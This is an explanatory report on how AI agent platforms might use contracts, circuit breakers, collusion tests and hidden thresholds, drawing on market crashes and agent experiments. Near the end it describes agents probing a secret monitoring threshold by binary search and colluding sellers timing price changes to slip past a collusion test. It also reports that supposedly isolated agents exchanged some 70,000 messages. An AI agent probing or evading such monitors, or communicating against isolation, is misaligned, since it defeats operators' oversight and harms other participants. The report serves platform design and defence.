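Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Earlier researchers had attributed defection to reasoning in particular. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), for example, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models struggled to cooperate in a public goods game in which some models without reasoning did well.

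The order of the top three mechanisms is uncertain, because the margins of error are 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediators and 0.04 for contracts, and each combination of models had only three runs. It is clearer that reputation worked poorly. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. Showing models more history seems to have made the results slightly worse, so a platform may gain little cooperation by publishing detailed records of its agents' conduct.

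Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, which the averages don't show. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. GPT-4o did worst with a mediator, at 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate.

The models were fairly good at writing the contracts themselves. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it.

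Joint tasks often resemble another game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is best for each player as long as the others cooperate too. Without a mechanism, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly missed the better outcome. Every mechanism except contracts solved this. Contracts did not help GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they were too complicated for these models. A simpler rule, such as letting agents choose in turn, may be enough here.

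The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a contest among the same six models. An owner could train an agent to exploit the others, but Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work. Their agents also knew every payoff exactly, and the software carried out every contract without error.

The traveller's dilemma shows why a platform cannot adopt these mechanisms everywhere. The game works like a price war, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other until both reach the bottom. A contract that keeps two travellers at 5 dollars would also keep two sellers at a high price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else. A platform that offers enforceable contracts would therefore have to check what each contract is for and refuse those that fix prices or divide up customers.

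## Circuit breakers

Fines, contracts and usage caps all require a platform to know in advance which behaviour it wants to change. A circuit breaker requires less foresight. It automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, whatever the cause, so that people or programs have time to find out what is happening. Most of the evidence comes from stock exchanges, which adopted the idea after the crash of October 1987. (An unrelated method of training language models to break off harmful answers has the same name.)

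### The parts of a breaker

The designer of a circuit breaker must choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, how much of the system to cover, what happens when the breaker trips, and how activity restarts. The table shows these choices for three breakers in use today. The figures for single stocks come from Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*, an explanatory web page.

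| | US market-wide halt | US single-stock price band | Software breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured quantity** | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous close | A stock's price relative to its recent level | Share of requests to a service that fail |
| **Threshold** | 7, 13 or 20 per cent | 5 or 10 per cent either way, depending on the stock | Chosen by the engineer, for example half of the last 20 requests |
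| **Scope** | All stocks | One stock | One program's link to one service |
| **Action** | Trading stops | Trades outside the band are impossible, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | The program stops sending requests |
| **Restart** | After 15 minutes, or the next day at 20 per cent | After five minutes | After a wait, if a few trial requests succeed |

Sifat and Mohamad (2020) distinguish trading halts from price limits, which block trades at certain prices but let trading continue at others. The difference matters when a single order is wrong. In June 2010, soon after US exchanges introduced halts for individual stocks, someone entered an order to trade Citigroup shares at $3.31 when the market price was about $3.80. According to Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010), the circuit breaker helped prevent a much larger fall,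 and the New York Stock Exchange later cancelled the trade. A price limit of 5 per cent either side of $3.80 would have blocked any trade below $3.61, so the mistaken order could not have executed and others could have kept trading.

Software circuit breakers deal with overload. DZone's *Architecture patterns the circuit breaker* explains that continued traffic can make a struggling service worse, so the breaker cuts off traffic to let the service recover. If 10,000 waiting agents then return at once, they can overload the service again, so these breakers usually let a few trial requests through first. A platform can also use random delays to spread out the agents' return.

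### Time for information

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, explain how a halt can help. A buyer during a crash can place a market order, which executes at whatever price is available when it arrives, or a limit order, which sets the highest price the buyer will pay. Neither lets the buyer adjust the order to everything that other traders' orders would reveal, so when selling is very heavy, prices can end up far from where fully informed traders would have set them.

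Suppose owners want to sell 1,000 shares and ten funds would each buy 100 at 95. If seven funds stay away because they can't tell what price they would get, the other three have to buy more than 300 shares each, and will do so only at a much lower price. A halt gives the exchange time to publish how many shares are on sale and collect orders for a single auction, so the seven funds can take part without guessing the price.

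By this argument, a pause is useful only if participants learn something during it. If a platform stops its agents for a minute and shows them nothing new, they have little reason to act differently afterwards.

### The rush before a halt

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more variable and the original movement larger.

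An invented example shows the incentive. A fund has two hours to sell its shares. Selling a fraction *x* of them within an hour costs it *x*², because large sales push the price down. Without a halt, it does best to sell half in each hour. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that a halt closes the market for the second hour, and that being stuck with all the shares would cost 2. The expected cost is

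$$x^2 + (1-p)(1-x)^2 + 2p(1-x),$$

which is lowest when the fund sells a fraction 1/(2 − *p*) in the first hour. That fraction rises from a half without a halt to two-thirds if a halt has a 50 per cent chance, and to five-sixths at 80 per cent. If every fund does the same, the price falls faster and the halt becomes more likely.

Subrahmanyam also finds that traders may move from the main market to a smaller one, even if the halt would close both. Price variability and liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) then fall in the main market and rise in the smaller one. An operator who looked only at prices on its own platform could conclude that the breaker had calmed trading when some of the trading had moved elsewhere.

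Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find a similar effect in a model of a market that otherwise works perfectly. Two investors disagree about how fast a company will grow, and the share price is normally an average of their valuations, weighted by wealth. The optimist often borrows money to buy more shares, which is safe only if it can sell some when bad news arrives. It can't sell once the breaker closes the market, so it must hold no shares bought with borrowed money when trading stops. The price then has to fall to what the pessimist will pay.

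If the optimist values a share at 100 and has 80 per cent of the wealth, and the pessimist values it at 90, the price is normally 98 but falls to 90 when the breaker closes the market. If the pessimist has only 5 per cent of the wealth, the price falls further, from 99.5 to 90. This explains why a breaker increases volatility more when the pessimists are few, a result that Chen and colleagues call surprising.

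The optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, which pulls the price towards it. Economists call this the magnet effect. A tight threshold still makes very large daily price ranges less common, but it increases volatility and makes medium-sized ranges more common. Chen and colleagues also warn that a breaker will trip more often than data from before its introduction suggest, so a designer who relies on those data may set the threshold too tight.

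In this 2017 draft, a halt reduces welfare because it stops investors from sharing risk, and the market has no flaw for it to correct. In the published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm if they trade mainly to share risk, and can help if they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan article by Vereckey, reports that real prices broadly match the model. Chen and colleagues used transactions in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading volume increased, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and further falls became more likely. Bad news could produce some of this pattern by itself, since markets are often turbulent after a large fall whether or not a halt is near.

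### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known successful pause lasted five seconds, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint staff report published that September by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large fund was selling S&P 500 futures through a program that set its pace by the volume of recent trading, without regard to price. Fast trading firms resold the contracts to each other, which increased the volume and caused the program to sell faster.

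Futures prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's software detected that automatic sell orders were about to push the price down further and paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised, then recovered.

The pause covered only the futures. Many individual stocks kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the stocks' 2:40 prices. The pause probably helped the futures market, but nobody knows what would have happened without it.

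A five-second pause is too short for people to discuss what is going wrong, but very long for programs that react within milliseconds. An agent built on a language model may need several seconds for one response, so such agents would need a longer pause to get the same benefit. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that selling too quickly may have made the price drop worse. If so, limiting the selling program's speed could have helped before any breaker was needed.

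### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent below the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

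Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The 1997 halt in the United States did not immediately stabilise the market either. At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October, the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or about 4.5 per cent, which triggered a 30-minute halt. The index reached the next threshold, a fall of 550 points, 24 minutes after trading restarted, and the market closed for the day. The market stabilised the following day, and US regulators later replaced the point thresholds with wider percentage ones.

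A small change in the threshold can greatly change how often a circuit breaker trips by chance. If an index moves at random with a daily standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, it will fall 5 per cent below the previous close at some point on about one day in 22, and 7 per cent below on about one day in 200. With a standard deviation of 1 per cent, either fall would almost never happen by chance. Chen told Vereckey that China should have set wider thresholds than the United States because its market is more volatile. China's two thresholds were also only two points apart, so when trading resumed after the first halt, everyone knew that a small further fall would close the market for the day.

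The US breaker then tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold within six minutes of the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, and shortly before 1 p.m. on 18 March. It never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on the four days, so on the first three it ended below the level that had tripped the breaker.

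Backpack Learn says that March 2020 proved that breakers work. A 2021 review by a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded more cautiously that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Chen saw no obvious signs that trading had broken down before the halts, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. The three early halts provide little evidence about the magnet effect during the trading day, because the index reached the threshold almost as soon as trading began.

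*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examines a small stock market that already had breakers in October 1987. It finds that the breakers reduced the initial price loss and the surplus of sell orders the next morning, but had no effect on how far prices fell in the long run. The exchange also published the imbalance between buy and sell orders an hour before each auction, so the smaller initial loss fits Greenwald and Stein's argument that traders need information during a pause. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy judges that most theoretical results count against stopping trade at all, because prices cannot reflect new information while the market is closed.

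### Measuring something other than price

A price threshold halts trading whether prices fall sharply because the market is failing or because of bad news. Chen therefore advises regulators to look for more direct signs of disorderly trading. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when liquidity becomes too low, though a large price change will often occur at the same time. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a volatility threshold causes a weaker magnet effect than a price threshold.

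These alternatives have not been comparably tested in real crises, and a badly set threshold can do harm whatever it measures. *Circuit breakers and market runs* cites anecdotal evidence from China and the United States that poorly calibrated breakers can cause runs instead of preventing them.

A similar run could happen on a shared computing budget. Suppose five agents each need 200 credits a day from a common pool, and the platform pauses all of them once they have used 900 between them. An agent that waits until the afternoon may get nothing, so all five start their jobs early, even jobs that could have waited. Giving each agent its own allowance of 180 credits keeps the total at 900 and removes the reason to rush, because no agent can use up another's share.

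### A breaker can protect a cartel

A sharp price fall can signal trouble in a stock market, but in a retail market it may mean that a colluding seller has undercut the others. A circuit breaker that then halts sales takes away that seller's reward for undercutting. This is an inference from the pricing model, and nobody seems to have tested it.

In the two-seller market, each colluding seller earns 0.34 per period at a price of 1.92. A seller that makes the most profitable undercut, to about 1.66, earns 0.41. If the platform suspends all sales a quarter of the way through the period, the undercutter earns only 0.10, so it would have done better to keep colluding even if its rival never retaliated. The halt removes the gain from undercutting if it starts within about the first four-fifths of the period.

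A circuit breaker's effect on collusion depends largely on what the platform does when the breaker trips. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which two sellers can sustain the monopoly price by threatening to compete forever if either undercuts. In these calculations, the undercutter charges 1.66 and trips the breaker a quarter of the way through the period, except in the last row, where the freeze starts immediately.

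| Platform's response to the price cut | Discount factor needed to collude |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Suspends all sales for the rest of the period | 0 |
| Restores the earlier prices for the rest of the period | 0.14 |
| Freezes the new prices for ten periods | 0.91 |

Freezing prices makes collusion harder because a seller that undercuts its rival keeps its new customers during the freeze, when the rival cannot respond. A freeze works like a longer interval between price changes and has the same weakness, since sellers that discount future profits only for interest are patient enough to collude anyway. It also prevents a seller that has mistyped a price from correcting it until the freeze ends.

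A circuit breaker protects a cartel much less if its threshold is wide. A cut from 1.92 to 1.66 is about 14 per cent. If the breaker trips at 10 per cent, a seller can cut its price by slightly less than that and still get more than nine-tenths of the extra profit from the full cut. With a 5 per cent threshold, it gets a little over half.

A platform can reduce the problem by measuring the average price instead of each seller's own. In a market with ten sellers, a 14 per cent cut by one seller lowers the average by 1.4 per cent, too little to trip a 5 per cent breaker. If the others followed, the breaker would trip and interrupt the price war. This would weaken the threat of punishment, but the breaker would also interrupt ordinary competition, and buyers lose if the platform then restores the old prices.

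### Halting a market on suspicion

A platform could instead use a breaker against collusion and trip it when sellers' behaviour looks coordinated. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce each other and similar responses by supposedly independent agents. In their example, a marketplace automatically suspends agents whose prices rise together.

A circuit breaker triggered by a test for collusion will often trip wrongly if collusion is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 markets are collusive, and the test detects 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of competitive markets. It would then flag 45 collusive markets and about 48 competitive ones, so roughly half of the flagged markets would be competitive.

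| | Markets | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 50 | 45 |
| Competitive | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 |

About 51 per cent of the alarms are false, although the test sounds accurate. If 30 per cent of the markets were collusive, only 11 per cent of the alarms would be false. Running the test every day would also falsely trip the breaker in a competitive market about 18 times a year, if the errors are independent from one day to the next.

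Requiring a second test before a halt would reduce false alarms to about 6 per cent of the total, if the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Unrelated errors are hard to achieve, because sellers whose costs rise on the same day, or whose agents run on the same model, can look coordinated in both tests.

Idowu and colleagues recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal would lead only to closer observation, and a stronger one to an audit and perhaps limits on communication. Sanctions would require strong evidence. This approach suits a test that produces many false alarms, because a mistaken audit harms honest sellers and their customers much less than a mistaken halt.

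Pausing the agents after a correct alarm may achieve little if they then resume where they stopped. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, most pairs of Q-learners returned to the same prices from any starting point. A pause would not change what they had learned. Language-model agents that open at high prices could do so again after the restart. To have a lasting effect, the restart rule has to change something, for example by requiring different instructions or adding a new seller.

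### Breakers for populations of agents

Reid and colleagues use the term "circuit breaker" broadly to include limits on a single agent as well as pauses of a whole system. A limit on one agent can cap how fast it acts, how much it consumes in total or how often it calls its tools. They acknowledge that setting these thresholds is difficult.

For a shared resource, Reid and colleagues propose tiered responses that include rate limits and throttling as well as a pause of the whole system. Throttling lets some work continue, so a false alarm does less harm than it would with a full stop. It may also weaken the rush to act before the threshold is reached, since agents would face slower service instead of none, although Reid and colleagues don't make that argument.

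Reid and colleagues also describe a feedback loop among buyers' agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer responds by raising its price, the agents all move to the next insurer, and the cycle repeats. They suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, and monitoring that can slow or pause switching when too many agents switch at once.

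Switching also rewards an insurer for cutting its price. If only a tenth of the customers who want to switch can do so before rivals respond, a price cut wins far fewer customers. A breaker on switching could therefore protect colluding insurers, as could a breaker on price falls. Spreading the switches over a few hours might prevent the surge and still leave most of the reward, if rivals change their prices less often than every few hours.

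When agents are not supposed to communicate at all, message volume is much easier to interpret than prices, and even a low threshold should cause few false alarms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files the month before.

Simulations provide some evidence on how circuit breakers affect artificial traders, though the traders are far simpler than language-model agents. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which some traders place mistaken orders for a fixed time, and falling prices set off further automatic sales. Large price swings were prevented both by a trading halt and by a price limit, which blocks orders too far from an earlier price.

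The halt instead reduced the number of mistaken orders that reached the market, because the period of mistaken orders continued to run down while trading was closed. A halt would therefore help less against an agent whose fault lasts until someone repairs it, because the agent would repeat the mistake after trading resumed. The simulated traders also did not change their behaviour in anticipation of a halt, whereas the study notes that real investors would, by placing orders exactly at a price limit. The study therefore provides little evidence about the magnet effect.

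There seems to be no published test of a system-wide breaker on a large population of language-model agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforced rules under which individual firms could be suspended, but suspensions were rare and were combined with warnings and fines, so the experiment does not show the effect of suspension alone.

### Who can stop the agents

An organisation can pause all of its own agents. On a shared platform, the operator can pause all agents if the participants have agreed to this. Idowu and colleagues argue that people should be able to freeze the system or suspend particular agents when an automatic alarm suggests widespread collusion. They add that the team responsible for the agents' performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, because it has a reason to keep the agents running.

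On the open internet, no operator can halt every agent. An organisation can limit its own agents and refuse to deal with suspicious ones, but a fault may keep spreading through tools, marketplaces and identity services that others run. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought these operators together to agree on joint halts. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting services across many platforms.

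Partial halts have the weakness that Subrahmanyam described. If one marketplace pauses and its competitors stay open, agents can take their orders elsewhere within seconds, and the surge may overwhelm a smaller market. A related problem occurred during the flash crash, when prices of individual stocks kept collapsing after the futures market had paused.

### Hidden thresholds

Reid and colleagues say that the conditions that trip a resource breaker must be hidden from agents so that the agents can't game the breaker. If agents know that throttling starts at 900 credits, they can rush to use the pool before throttling begins. Similarly, if colluding sellers know that a test flags price changes made within the same minute, they can change their prices two minutes apart.

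Idowu and colleagues note that agents may infer monitoring rules through repeated interaction, so a secret threshold may not stay secret. If a fixed threshold lies between 0 and 100 requests a minute, an agent can locate it to within one request in seven attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Some of those attempts would trip the breaker, which sets the agent back if a trip stops only the agent that caused it. If a trip stops everyone, an agent might use what it has learned to shut out its rivals when that benefits it.

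Hidden thresholds also burden honest agents, which have to keep larger reserves or avoid long tasks if they don't know when their access might stop. In the model by Chen and colleagues, investors sell because they fear being unable to trade, and hiding the threshold does not remove that fear. It may spread the selling over a wider range of prices instead of concentrating it near one price, but the model doesn't cover this case because it assumes a known threshold.

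Deterrence also depends on agents knowing what the platform will penalise. A seller can't avoid behaviour it doesn't know is suspicious, and an owner whose agent loses access without explanation has little basis for an appeal.

A platform can publish most of the rule and keep only the threshold uncertain. It could announce that it will slow all agents for five minutes when their total requests per minute reach a threshold between 800 and 1,000. If it draws a new threshold from that range every day, agents that test the limit one day learn little about the next day's threshold, but they still know that the platform will not slow them while their total stays below 800. The platform could also give each day's threshold to an auditor in advance, so that it can later prove it did not time a slowdown to suit itself.
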